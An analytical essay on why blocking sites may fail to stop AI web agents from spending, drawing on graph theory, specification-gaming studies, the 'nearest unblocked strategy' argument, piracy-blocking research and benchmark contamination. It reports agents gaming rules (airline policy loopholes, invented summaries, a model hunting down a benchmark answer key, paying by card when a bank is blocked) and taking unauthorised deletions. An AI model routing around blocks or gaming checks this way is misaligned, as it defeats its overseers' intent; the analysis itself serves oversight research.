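Diestel, in *Connectivity*, a chapter of his graph theory textbook, calls Karl Menger's 1927 theorem one of the subject's cornerstones. Menger proved that the smallest number of points someone must delete to cut every path between two endpoints, without deleting the endpoints themselves, equals the largest number of paths that share no point except those endpoints. If five paths share no other point, each deletion breaks at most one of them, so cutting them all takes at least five deletions. It is harder to prove that when no more than five such paths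 exist at once, five well-chosen deletions are always enough.

Suppose an agent can reach 200 shops. Each shop has the user's only card on file and sends its payments through one of two processors, so there are 200 routes from the agent to the card. Cutting them all takes 200 blocks at the shops, two at the processors, or one at the card. Menger's theorem also gives a minimum of one, because every route passes through the card and so no two are separate.

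Blocking the bank's website removes none of the 200 routes, because none of them passes through it. If the agent could also sign in to the bank and make a transfer, the block would remove only that 201st route.

Now suppose the user saves a second card with every shop, and both processors handle both cards. The number of routes doubles to 400. Blocking at the shops or the processors takes as many blocks as before, but blocking at the cards now takes two. Menger's theorem also gives a minimum of two blocks, because one route can use the first processor and the first card while another uses the second of each.

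A gift balance at one of the shops changes the count differently. The shop deducts purchases from the balance itself, without using a processor, so there is one extra route that avoids both processors and the card. (This assumes that the user wants to protect the balance as well as the money in the bank.)

| Where the user blocks | One card | Two cards | One card and a gift balance |
|---|---|---|---|
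| At the shops | 200 blocks | 200 blocks | 200 blocks |
| At the processors | 2 blocks | 2 blocks | 3 blocks, including one for the balance |
| At the sources of funds | 1 block | 2 blocks | 2 blocks |
| At the bank's website | Removes none of the 200 routes | Removes none of the 400 routes | Removes none of the 201 routes |

When the user can pay only by card, blocking the two processors stops every purchase. Once the user also has a gift balance, the same two blocks leave a route open. Anyone who relies on a bottleneck therefore needs to check it again whenever the user gets a new way to pay. An employer that wants to limit its own spending also has to count the route in which the agent emails a colleague who pays with a company card, even though this route doesn't use the card available to the agent.

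The example also shows why blocking most of the shops achieves less than it seems to. If the user blocks 199 of them, the agent loses 199 permissions and has fewer goods to choose from, but the last shop can still charge the same card up to the same limit. The agent's authority to spend shrinks only to the extent that the last shop sells less or charges less than the others did.

The user may not be able to put the smallest set of blocks in place. A user can't block the shops' messages to a processor, but has some control over the card. In a real payment, the card network or the bank that issued the card could also apply a limit. Blocking the card outright would stop the user's own purchases too, but the agent could still read all 200 shops' pages and compare their printers, which it couldn't do if the shops were blocked.

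Finding the smallest set of blocks gets harder when one measure affects many points at once. In *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, Sheyner and Wing draw similar graphs of the ways an intruder could move through a computer network, then look for the fewest measures that would stop the intruder. This problem is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every large case quickly, so they settle for approximate answers. Category blocks can raise the same kind of problem, because each one removes many sites and the categories may overlap. With only 70 or so categories, a computer could probably find a good combination, but only if someone could first list the sites that take payments.

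### How complete a list has to be

Many users can block only sites, so they have to stop spending at the shops. Suppose 50 shops sell a suitable printer and would accept the stored card. Suppose also that the list catches each shop with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all 50 is 0.95 multiplied by itself 50 times:

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077, or about 8%.

On average, the list misses two or three shops. If it includes each shop with probability 0.99, the chance of a complete list rises to about 61%. A 95% chance of a complete list requires a probability of about 0.999 for each shop. With 200 usable shops, a probability of 0.99 for each gives only a 13% chance of a complete list.

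When purchases are blocked at the card, only one block has to work. If it has a 95% chance of working, the chance of stopping every purchase made with that card is also 95%, however many shops there are.

A catch rate of 0.95 is close to the best coverage Vallina and colleagues found among labelling services, although a label also has to be correct to catch a site.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Subdomains usually carry the larger site's label, so a labelling service may well catch all the small shops on one hosting platform or miss them all. If the 50 shops fall into ten groups of five, and the list catches or misses each group as a whole, the chance of a complete list is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If all 50 shops were in one group, it would be 95%.

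So if misses cluster, the chance of a complete list is higher than 8%. But the average number of missed shops is the same whether or not misses cluster, so an incomplete list leaves more shops open when they do. In the grouped example, every incomplete list leaves at least five shops open.

The calculation also assumes that each shop is equally likely to be on the list, and dropping that assumption makes the result worse. If the list includes each of 40 well-known shops with probability 0.99 and each of ten obscure ones with probability 0.79, the average is still 0.95, but the chance of a complete list falls to about 6%, assuming the misses are independent.

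The category's definition can matter more than any of this. A block on "Shopping" cannot catch a printer seller that belongs under "Home and Garden". If even one of the 50 stores is such a seller, the list cannot be complete, however well the service labels the other 49.

Someone would have to test a particular list against a particular set of shops to replace these figures with real ones. The clustering could change the answer a lot, but it can't help with a shop that the definition leaves out.

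### Routes that nobody takes

A shop that the list missed arguably does no harm unless the agent goes there, and an agent that always buys from the same three shops may never open the two that were missed. In *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, Bishop (1988) acknowledges that a de facto path in his graphs shows only that information can pass along it, not whether it ever has. For the purposes of the model, he assumes that whatever can happen has happened.

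He and Snyder had described the worst-case assumption in their earlier paper as prudent but perhaps not very realistic, because it requires everyone along a path to cooperate perfectly. They suggested counting how many people would have to cooperate, since it is harder to enlist many people than a few. This works reasonably well for the colleague, who might refuse to buy the printer or ask questions first, but less well for shops, whose software is designed to accept orders from signed-in customers.

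The strength of the objection depends on what the user fears. If the user is worried that the agent will sometimes buy something by accident, blocking the shops it visits every week could prevent most of those purchases, even if hundreds of other shops stay open. A user who wants fewer mistakes and doesn't need a guarantee can reasonably accept an incomplete list.

The objection is much weaker against prompt injection, because the attacker can choose where to send the agent and may pick a shop that no ordinary task would lead to. (Security researchers call a program tricked into misusing its authority a confused deputy.) The objection is also weaker if a blocked agent looks for another way to finish its task, because it may then reach shops it had never needed before.

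The graph doesn't have enough information to settle these questions. A shop that sells five-dollar cables and a shop that sells five-thousand-dollar cameras each count as one path. The graph also gives the same weight to an order that takes two clicks and one that requires opening an account and waiting a week for approval. Analysts of network attacks sometimes assign a difficulty or probability to each arrow, then search for the easiest or most likely path. For web agents, those numbers would have to come from observing what agents do when they are blocked.

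The graph also doesn't show intent. An agent follows the same path when it orders the printer the user asked for, when it orders one by mistake, and when it obeys an instruction hidden in an advertisement. Deleting the shop from the graph stops all three orders, including the one the user wanted.

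## Why a goal-directed agent finds a substitute

A graph of routes shows where an agent could go after a block, but an agent that can't open the bank's website might report the problem and stop. Whether it looks for another route depends on how it chooses its actions. Researchers studied this question in much simpler systems before browser agents existed, and found that those trained to reach a goal often reached it in ways nobody intended.

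### Specification gaming

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective or rule while defeating its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of around 60 examples assembled at the AI company DeepMind. Many come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward.

Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking up and placing the block was difficult, so the arm learned to flip it over, which raised the bottom face without stacking anything. Another agent steered a boat in the game Coast Runners. Its designers wanted it to finish the race quickly, and gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The agent went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

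The reward was the only description of the task that either system had, so a system can game its reward without intending to cheat. The same inventiveness can also be welcome. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped block at one end of a spectrum and, at the other, the move that surprised experts when the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. They know of no objective way to separate the two kinds of solution.

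Language models have a much better idea of what people want, but they game specifications too. Anthropic documented a case in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, its November 2025 report on the model's tests. The model played a customer service agent for an airline whose policy forbade changes to basic economy bookings. When simulated customers asked for a change, the model sometimes cancelled the booking and made a new one for the new dates, reasoning that this was not a "modification". In other cases it upgraded the customer to a higher cabin class and then changed the flight, which the policy allowed for that class. Each step followed the rules, but the customer got the change that the policy was supposed to prevent.

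Anthropic thought the model was responding to customers' distress. When one customer had to reschedule after a death in the family, the model wrote in its reasoning, "This is heartbreaking". Whether using the loopholes was a fault is debatable. The correct answer on the test was a refusal, so the model lost marks, but Anthropic called the results "nuanced" and sent the test's makers corrections that dealt with the loopholes. A real airline might not have minded, because a customer who upgrades pays the difference in fare.

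When Anthropic reworded the policy to say it was meant to prevent changes by any means, the model stopped using the loopholes. The company advises businesses to write precise policies, particularly if they want to prevent "specific outcomes, rather than merely specific methods".

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested leading models on eight kinds of task, each designed with a flaw they could exploit. Every model did so at least some of the time in most of the tasks. In one task, a model had to summarise an article, but the file was empty. The grading program checked only the format of the answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program and then invented a summary.

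### Persistence, rule-breaking and attacks

Suppose a company blocks financial sites because it wants its agents never to spend money. An employee asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice by bank transfer, but the bank's website is blocked. The supplier also accepts cards, so the agent pays with a company card saved in the browser. This is specification gaming, even if nobody told the agent why the sites were blocked, because the agent complied with the block but defeated its purpose.

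If the company had no rule against spending and the bank's website were down, the same card payment would be ordinary persistence, and the employee would probably be pleased. In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent should try another way after a technical fault, but stop and tell the user after a refusal.

If the agent's instructions also said "never pay by card", the card payment would break a rule instead of gaming one. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes a simulated bank that capped each transfer at $1,000 and explicitly banned splitting larger sums. Small open models sometimes split a transfer anyway. Without the ban, splitting would have been a way of gaming the cap. A clearer rule can prevent gaming, but it won't stop an agent that disregards rules it has already read.

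Prompt injection differs from both because the goal comes from an outsider. If the supplier's page contained hidden instructions to pay a fraudster, a filter that detected them could stop the payment. Such a filter would find nothing in the invoice case because the goal is the employee's own.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

The argument that a blocked agent will tend to find a substitute comes from Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote most of the ones about AI safety.

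The article describes a hypothetical AI system whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish, but as its abilities grow, it plans to give people heroin. When the programmers subtract 100 points from the value it places on this, it switches to cocaine. They add penalties for every prohibited drug, and it considers inventing a new one. They penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and it plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin, then to pay humans to do it. Each new plan makes the smallest change that avoids the latest penalty, because the nearest alternatives appeal to the system for the same reason heroin did.

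Arbital compares an agent that finds a substitute for a blocked action to a business that expects no punishment as long as it obeys the letter of the law. When a government outlaws a profitable practice, such businesses often switch to a very similar one that is barely legal.

For a web agent, the argument needs five premises:

1. The agent selects actions for their outcome.
2. The block leaves the outcome as desirable as before.
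3. There are many near-equivalent ways to reach the outcome.
4. The agent can find one of them and afford to use it.
5. Nothing in the agent represents the purpose of the rule.

Each of these is open to objection, and some are much easier to defend than others.

### Choosing actions for their outcome

If the agent keeps looking for a step that will get the invoice paid, it is selecting actions for their outcome. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, commented on the article that he didn't expect anyone to build a system that maximises one thing minus a list of penalties, because that design "looks totally doomed". He thought sophisticated AI systems might not pursue explicitly represented goals. Yudkowsky suggested that their real disagreement was about whether advanced systems would search many options for the best one, which he expected they would.

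Christiano's description fits today's web agents fairly well, even though a language model has no written formula for the value of a paid invoice. The premise requires only a search that continues until something meets the same criterion. Arbital gives the example of a bad chess program that, for some strange reason, keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board. If its programmer forbids that, the program may well move the queen to the left edge for the same reason. Claude Opus 4.5 had no formula for helping airline customers either, but it looked for a permitted way to change their flights and found two.

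The second premise is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the agent's preferences among four options were as follows. (The figures are invented.)

| Option | Before the block | After the block | If unwanted spending also counts as −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay by bank transfer | 10 | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Pay by card | 9 | 9 | −11 |
| Ask the employee what to do | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Give up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

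The block removes the best option and leaves the others unchanged, so the agent pays by card. It would ask instead only if something lowered the value of the card payment below 4. An aversion to unwanted spending would do that, but a list of blocked sites doesn't.

The objection is that a refusal can also change what the agent believes. A new employee who found the company's bank blocked would probably wonder whether they were allowed to pay the invoice at all, and ask someone. An agent that reacted the same way would value the card payment less after the block.

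Some agents ask permission more often than others. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave programming agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder, and counted the runs in which they did something the user hadn't authorised, such as deleting the only copy of a set of passwords. OpenHands, an agent framework that asks before continuing, took unauthorised actions in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. Three products with looser permissions did so in 5.4% to 27.7%. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. These agents weren't facing a block, but an agent that asks before deleting a file will presumably also ask before trying another way to pay.

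Letting models decline a task has had more uneven results. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models that they could skip or abandon a task they couldn't complete. Gaming fell sharply in models from OpenAI and xAI but stayed about the same or rose slightly in the others. When asked to summarize a missing article, almost every model with permission to skip the task invented a summary less than 3% of the time, but permission to give up worked less well on programming problems.

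Asking interrupts the user, so developers have a reason to limit it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave, lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks as a fault. An agent also asks only if something prompts it to. The agent that ordered a printer in the earlier example never tried to open a blocked site, so it met no refusal that might have made it stop and ask.

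### How many substitutes there are

Arbital uses tic-tac-toe to show when an exclusion works. If we forbid an agent to play in the centre, we can check that none of the other eight squares is as useful, since the centre lies on four of the eight winning lines, each corner on three and each remaining square on two. We know exactly what the ban achieves because we can list every move. In the real world, someone who forbids heroin can't list every other drug or trick that would have much the same effect.

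Spending money on the web is much more like the case of the drugs than the case of the squares, because nobody can list every shop that would accept the company's card.

But a domain can be rich in one respect and simple in another. In the earlier example, all 200 shops charged the same card, so limiting the card would be closer to banning the centre square. The premise is therefore true of websites but may be false of other places where a company could put the restriction.

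An agent may also fail to find a substitute that exists, because it runs out of time or money or gives up after a few failures. A substitute may also be too slow or expensive to use, in which case the agent may well report that it couldn't pay.

This is a good reason to doubt that a given agent will get around a given block. It is a weaker reason when the block is meant to prevent spending, because shops try to be easy to find and order from. It also makes a successful test hard to interpret. In Arbital's story, the programmers add penalties until the system goes back to taking out the rubbish, and all seems well until the system becomes able to think of something new. If a company blocks financial sites and its agents stop spending money, the agents may have no other way to spend it, or they may not have found one yet.

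### Knowing what the rule is for

The last premise is the most doubtful for language models. Arbital defends it on the grounds that human values are too complicated to convey with a few prohibitions. For example, people understand "poisonous" as a single idea, but the rule separating poisonous molecules from others is very complicated. Chess avoids this difficulty because a program's designers can define a win exactly, even though they can't list all the good moves, so they don't have to keep patching the criteria for good play. A company can't define "spending we wouldn't want" as exactly, because the definition would have to cover cases such as free trials, loyalty points and orders payable on delivery.

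Arbital acknowledges that if a system's concept of "low-value" already included everything of low value, one instruction to avoid it would be enough. Language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing and can recognise a free trial that will later charge the customer, even if no one has defined it for them. Developers also direct them to look beyond the wording of a rule. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to respond to unclear instructions by considering what the business deploying it would most plausibly want. OpenAI instructs its models to follow the letter and the spirit of instructions from those with more authority.

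A model can understand what someone meant and still exploit the wording. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many of their possessions as they could while complying with users' requests. When a user asked for "some" of the possessions, such as gold rings, Llama 3.1 70B handed over only one item in 318 of 480 trials. When the researchers separately asked it how many the user wanted, it correctly answered every time that the user wanted more than one.

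The results varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave more than one item, but when the rules of a card game were ambiguous, it favored the reading that earned it more points. Most of the reasoning models tested, which were small ones derived from DeepSeek R1, didn't exploit the ambiguities. The experiment also gave models a goal that conflicted with the user's. Many web agents have no such goal, but the agent with the invoice does face a conflict between the employee's request and the company's rule.

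The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed that an AI system could learn a rule's purpose from a growing list of prohibitions. He imagined a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and they forbid that too. After several more colours, the owners have a long list and the robot still breaks vases. Armstrong suggested training the robot to identify what the prohibitions have in common, so that it would conclude that it shouldn't break any vases. He hoped that a system with enough varied examples might even infer very different prohibitions, such as one against imprisoning small children.

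The company's agent might see blocks on a bank, a broker and a cryptocurrency exchange and infer that it shouldn't spend money. But those blocks would fit equally well if the company wanted to keep its financial records private or stop the agent from making investments. Blocking more banks wouldn't help the agent choose between these explanations. It would need a different kind of example, such as a shop where it may read the prices but not place an order.

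Arbital presented learning from examples as unpromising, because people would be unlikely to provide enough of them to cover every important distinction. Armstrong's proposal is more plausible with modern models, which already have a concept of spending money and need only identify it as the relevant one. Armstrong also worried that a system might learn to manipulate the people who set the rules instead of learning what the rules were for.

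### Approving strategies instead of excluding them

Arbital concludes that AI systems should choose from strategies that people have actively approved, rather than from every conceivable strategy except those on a list. Such a list, like a deny-list, leaves the system free to use any option that people didn't think of, and the system will find more of these options as its abilities grow.

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes how a system might learn what people have approved. Suppose someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. The rule "odd numbers" fits these answers, but it also includes −1 and numbers with billions of digits. "Prime numbers from 3 to 19" fits too, and adds only 7, 11 and 17. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" would never permit anything new. A conservative category is a fairly simple rule that includes as little as possible.

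The same idea can apply to plans. A conservative planner would prefer steps similar to ones people have approved before, and would ask the user to check unusual ones. If the company's agent had ordered toner from only one stationery supplier, it could order there again, but it would ask before paying an unfamiliar shop.

The argument only partly supports this conclusion. It gives good reason to expect exclusions to fail when nobody can list the near-equivalents, but it doesn't show that an approved set contains no near-equivalents. If the company allow-lists the supplier's website so that agents can compare prices, it also approves a place where they can spend money. Arbital also warns that a sufficiently powerful search might find loopholes in whatever definition of "conservative" its designers use.

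The argument needs all five premises, so making any one of them false would also undermine it. A spending limit on the card leaves the agent few near-equivalents, and clearly telling the agent not to spend money conveys the rule's purpose. These measures may also preserve more of the agent's usefulness than approving every strategy in advance, since people use web agents partly to deal with sites nobody anticipated.

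### How the premises change as models improve

An agent is more likely to find a substitute and be able to use it when its model is better. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss, which makes it more important for designers to specify correctly what they want. A more capable web agent can also compare more suppliers and recover from more errors before it gives up.

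Some training also seems to make models pursue outcomes by whatever means the task permits. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. All four gamed their tasks more often after the training, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% on programming tasks but only 43% on the others, perhaps because much of the training involved programming. Letting models reason for longer had a smaller effect. All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed their tasks more at high effort, but the margins of error overlapped for three of them.

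Better abilities don't by themselves make an outcome more desirable after a block, and the number of close substitutes depends more on what the agent can access than on how capable it is. But people will probably connect more accounts and payment methods to agents they find useful, and each one may give the agent another way around the block.

The premise that nothing in the agent represents the rule's purpose may become less true. In the gold-ring experiment, only some of the smallest models misjudged what the user wanted. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that telling models directly not to use a particular exploit reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already rarely gamed its tasks. When models had to reach a sales quota, the instruction nearly eliminated invalid sales, but it had less effect on programming tasks.

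The researchers caution that people using real systems won't know every exploit in advance, so they can't forbid each one by name. A company that wants to prevent spending can instead tell the agent not to spend money, without listing every way it might. But the agent has to receive that instruction. If a proxy enforces the block and nobody has told the agent about it, even a very capable model may see only a page that won't load and treat the block as a fault to work around.

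## What happened when sites were blocked

The most detailed evidence on what happens after sites are blocked comes from online piracy, where humans look for ways around the blocks. More recently, AI researchers have blocked search agents from sites that contain the answers to test questions. None of these cases involves an agent spending its user's money, but in each, someone blocked sites to prevent something that could also be done through other sites.

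### Piracy blocks in Britain

Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied three sets of court-ordered blocks in the UK. The orders applied to six internet providers, which together had about 98% of the market. In 2012 the providers blocked The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site. They blocked 19 more video piracy sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. The pirated films stayed online, because the orders only stopped British customers from opening particular sites.

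The data came from a company that pays people to let it record their web browsing. For 2014, the researchers had the monthly visits of 24,620 people over seven months, with the blocks in the middle. For the two earlier years, the company would release only totals for ten groups of at least 200 people each, sorted by how often they had used the sites before the block.

The blocks applied to everyone, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Instead, they compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all. In 2014, people who had made at most one visit a month to the blocked sites increased their visits to paid streaming services such as Netflix from 1.5 a month to 2.2. The heaviest users, with 50 or more visits a month to the blocked sites, went from 1.0 to 3.2. Paid streaming was growing anyway, so the researchers attribute only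 the extra growth among heavier users to the blocks. They assume that both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, and they checked this against the months before each block.

Torrent sites help people download files from one another, cyberlockers store files for download, and some people used VPN services to get around the blocks. The first row of the table shows the raw drop in visits, while the other rows show the changes that the researchers attribute to the blocks.

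| Visits to | 2012: The Pirate Bay | 2013: 19 more sites | 2014: 53 more sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blocked sites | Fell 80–95% | Fell 80–90% | Fell 88% |
| Other piracy sites | Rose for torrent sites, no clear change for cyberlockers | Fell for cyberlockers, no fall for torrent sites | Fell |
| VPN services | Rose | Rose | No clear change |
| Paid streaming services | No lasting change | Rose 8% | Rose 7–12% |

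After The Pirate Bay was blocked in 2012, people did roughly what the nearest unblocked strategy argument predicts. The site's heaviest users went from about 231 visits a month to 12, while their visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 a month to 103. The rise was much smaller than the drop, but someone can download any number of films in one visit, so the counts don't show whether piracy fell or by how much.

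In 2013 and 2014, some people switched to legal services. For each monthly visit someone had made to the blocked sites before November 2014, their use of paid streaming grew by an extra 1.04%, which amounts to a 7% increase across everyone affected. Among only the people observed in all seven months, the figures were 1.69% and 12%.

The increase of 7% to 12% was modest, amounting to about 0.16 to 0.25 more streaming visits per affected person per month, or one extra visit every four to six months. The researchers also estimate that the 2014 blocks made affected people without a subscription 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points more likely to start one.

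Heavy users' visits to other piracy sites were already falling slightly before the 2014 blocks, so the researchers don't estimate how much of the later drop the blocks caused. The 8% figure for 2013 is based on only ten groups, and it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance under the strictest test. The researchers also followed people for only three months after each block, which may not be long enough for everyone to find a new piracy site they trust.

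The study was part of a Carnegie Mellon University initiative that receives unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, and the film industry had an interest in the results. The researchers state that they worked without outside control. Danaher says in TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* that once he has a studio's data for a project, he can publish whatever he finds.

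Later studies found effects in the same direction, but of different sizes. ITIF (2024), an American think tank that supports site blocking, reports a follow-up study in which two rounds of blocks in India raised the use of legal sites by 8.1% and 3.1%. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* describes another study that found only a marginal increase in television viewing.

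### Why blocking more sites worked better

Danaher and colleagues considered two reasons why blocking many sites might work when blocking one doesn't. Someone who loses a single site probably knows another, but someone who loses 20 may have to search for a new one, learn how it works and risk downloading malicious software. Alternatively, a large round of blocks might make people think the authorities have become serious about piracy in general.

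The 2013 results led them to prefer the first explanation. Visits fell at unblocked cyberlockers but not at unblocked torrent sites, and a general fear of enforcement should have reduced both. Some of the blocked sites collected links to files on cyberlockers, so blocking them made those files harder to find, while torrents were as easy to find as before.

This is a reasonable argument by elimination, but the researchers didn't measure anyone's searching directly. The years also differed in more than the number of blocked sites. Netflix launched in Britain only in January 2012, so people who lost The Pirate Bay that spring may have had a less attractive legal alternative than people in 2014.

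CEPS (2026), a European think tank that opposes blocking, also says that blocking merely seeks to make piracy more costly, and it warns of harmful side effects.

Removing the files can work better than blocking the sites that lead to them. Danaher and colleagues cite an earlier study of the closure of Megaupload, a file-hosting site with a vast store of pirated files. Links to those files on many other sites stopped working at once, and digital revenue from Hollywood films rose by 6.5% to 8.5%. But when the authorities closed Kino.to, a German site that mainly collected links, new link sites replaced it and legal viewing didn't increase. In the printer example, closing Kino.to was more like blocking one of the 200 shops than limiting the card, which is closer to what closing Megaupload did.

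### Search agents that find the answers

AI developers measure their models with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. An agent that can search the web during the test may find a page that contains both the question and the answer, and copy the answer instead of working it out. Researchers call this search-time contamination. Developers can try to prevent it by blocking the sites where the answers appear.

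Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI measured the effect of such a block in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). They gave three Perplexity search agents three benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. They then looked through the agents' sources for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data.

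The agents had retrieved a copy for about 3% of the questions. The rate was around 1% on the least affected benchmark and reached 4% on another. Two of the benchmarks' creators had restricted access to their own pages on Hugging Face, but other users had uploaded unrestricted copies.

The researchers then blocked Hugging Face and gave the agents the affected questions again. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. Because the questions were the same, the researchers could rule out that the leaked ones had merely been easier. But the leaked questions made up only 3% of the total, so the drop changes the score for a whole benchmark by only about half a percentage point.

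Hugging Face was probably not the only source of leaked answers. When the researchers limited the agents to pages published before each benchmark came out, scores on two of the three benchmarks fell below their normal level. Some of the newer pages presumably repeated or discussed the questions, but others may have contained legitimate new information, so leaks may not explain the whole drop.

The same block would have made little difference to some other agents. Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face, perhaps because their search tools couldn't read its data previews.

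Han and colleagues identified leaks by web address. In June 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues also checked what the pages contained, in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. They tested deep research agents, which run many searches before writing an answer, on medical questions, which circulate widely on forums and exam-preparation sites. On one benchmark taken from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent Tongyi Deep Research retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions.

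A suspicious address in the search results did not reliably indicate that the agent had benefited. On two of the six benchmarks, Tongyi did worse on questions where one appeared. Only finding the actual answer consistently helped. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, but they compared different questions and did not block any sites.

They also checked three commercial agents on 100 questions from an American medical licensing exam. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of them, but it hardly needed the leaks, since it scored 99% with web search and 97% without. Another agent, Valyu, opened no such pages, possibly because it searches selected sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. But on a benchmark built from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%, so limiting an agent to reputable sources doesn't prevent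 it from finding answers that those sources contain.

In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) tried a broader block when running agents on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. They blocked sites known to host benchmarks and any address containing a benchmark's name, and filtered search results the same way. They also restricted which files the agents could read.

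Before the researchers introduced a site filter and file limits, five agents had tried to reach benchmark material in 2.1% to 11.2% of their runs. Afterwards, the agents' overall scores fell by 0.1 to 5.1 percentage points. On the affected questions, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 46.5% for the agent with the largest drop, but only from 81.0% to 76.2% for another. The researchers say their measures virtually eliminated leaks. If so, the second agent could have solved most of those questions without help. Because the filter and the file limits were introduced together, the results don't show how much the filter achieved alone.

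### Claude Opus 4.6 and the missing entries

Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp results after its blocklist let some answers through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 originally reported a score of 86.81% in a set-up where one agent delegates work to several others. In March 2026, the company ran an improved check for cheating and found 11 questions that the model had solved in unintended ways. It added to the blocklist and reran those questions. The model still got eight of them right, which brought the corrected score to 86.57%.

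The correction doesn't list the sites the blocklist had missed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, a news report on Anthropic's account, gives more detail about two of the answers. After hundreds of failed searches, the model suspected that its question came from a benchmark, worked out which one and obtained the answer key. When it couldn't use the first copy, it found another elsewhere. It tried the same approach on 16 other questions without success, and on four of them it focused so much on the benchmark that it never gave a usable answer.

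Nobody had told the model not to do this. According to The Decoder, Anthropic doesn't consider it a security problem because the model had no restrictions on its search. This presumably means that the model's instructions contained no restrictions, since the correction describes "updating" a blocklist, which suggests that the search software already had one.

The model's behavior was still specification gaming, since the benchmark was meant to measure how well it could find information. An instruction not to look for the benchmark might have prevented this, but Anthropic's correction only changed the blocklist and didn't test such an instruction.

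Anthropic has published the blocklist it used for a different benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. Some of its 27 entries cover whole sites, including Hugging Face and several homework-help services. Others cover a single research paper, magazine article or social network post. The list seems to have grown as people noticed leaks, though Anthropic doesn't describe how it chose the entries.

Besides using the blocklist, the company had another Claude model read the record of every run, and people checked the runs it flagged. In February 2026 an improved version of this review found three more cases of cheating, which both the blocklist and the original review had missed. The score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%.

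### Whether the cost of searching deters an agent

The Perplexity agents and Claude Opus 4.6 seem to have reached leaked answers for different reasons. The Perplexity agents probably came across many of the copies while searching for something else, so blocking the site that held them removed much of the benefit. Opus 4.6 went looking for the answer key, and an agent that does that can keep looking if one copy is useless. In *LLM WikiLeaks*, Navi, Feldman and Nassi (2026) of Tel Aviv University studied logs from agents with restricted web access and found many intermediaries leading to the same destinations.

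If blocks discouraged British pirates by making them search, they may discourage an agent less. An agent doesn't get bored, and it can read an unfamiliar site in seconds. It may also be less deterred by the risk of malicious software than someone using their own computer. This is an inference, because none of these researchers compared how hard searching is for an agent and for a person.

Programming agents seem willing to retry. *Permission Denied* (2026) reports tests of agents under strict security rules. In runs where an agent tried to use a forbidden network connection, the system refused it 10.5 times on average. In runs where it lacked the necessary privileges on the computer, the average was 1.4. Ordinary software may have made some of the network attempts through automatic retries, so the model didn't necessarily choose to try ten times.

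Searching still costs money, because developers pay for computing by the token, a fragment of a word that models read or write. Opus 4.6 processed about 30 million tokens on one of the two BrowseComp questions. Anthropic also limits how many tokens a model may use on each question. It found most questions didn't need the full limit, but raising it from one million to ten million noticeably improved results on very hard ones. A lower limit would presumably have ended some of the searches for the answer key.

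A limit like this does much less to prevent spending, because shops are far easier to find than the answer key to BrowseComp. An agent with enough tokens to compare prices probably also has enough to find a second shop when the first is blocked. So a limit like this probably works mainly where substitutes for the blocked site are rare.

British pirates also had a legal alternative, a streaming subscription that gave them many of the same films. The nearest equivalent for a blocked agent is to report the problem and hand the task back. In the invoice example, asking the employee was worth 4 and paying by card was worth 9, so the agent would prefer to ask only if searching for another way to pay subtracted more than 5 from the value of paying.

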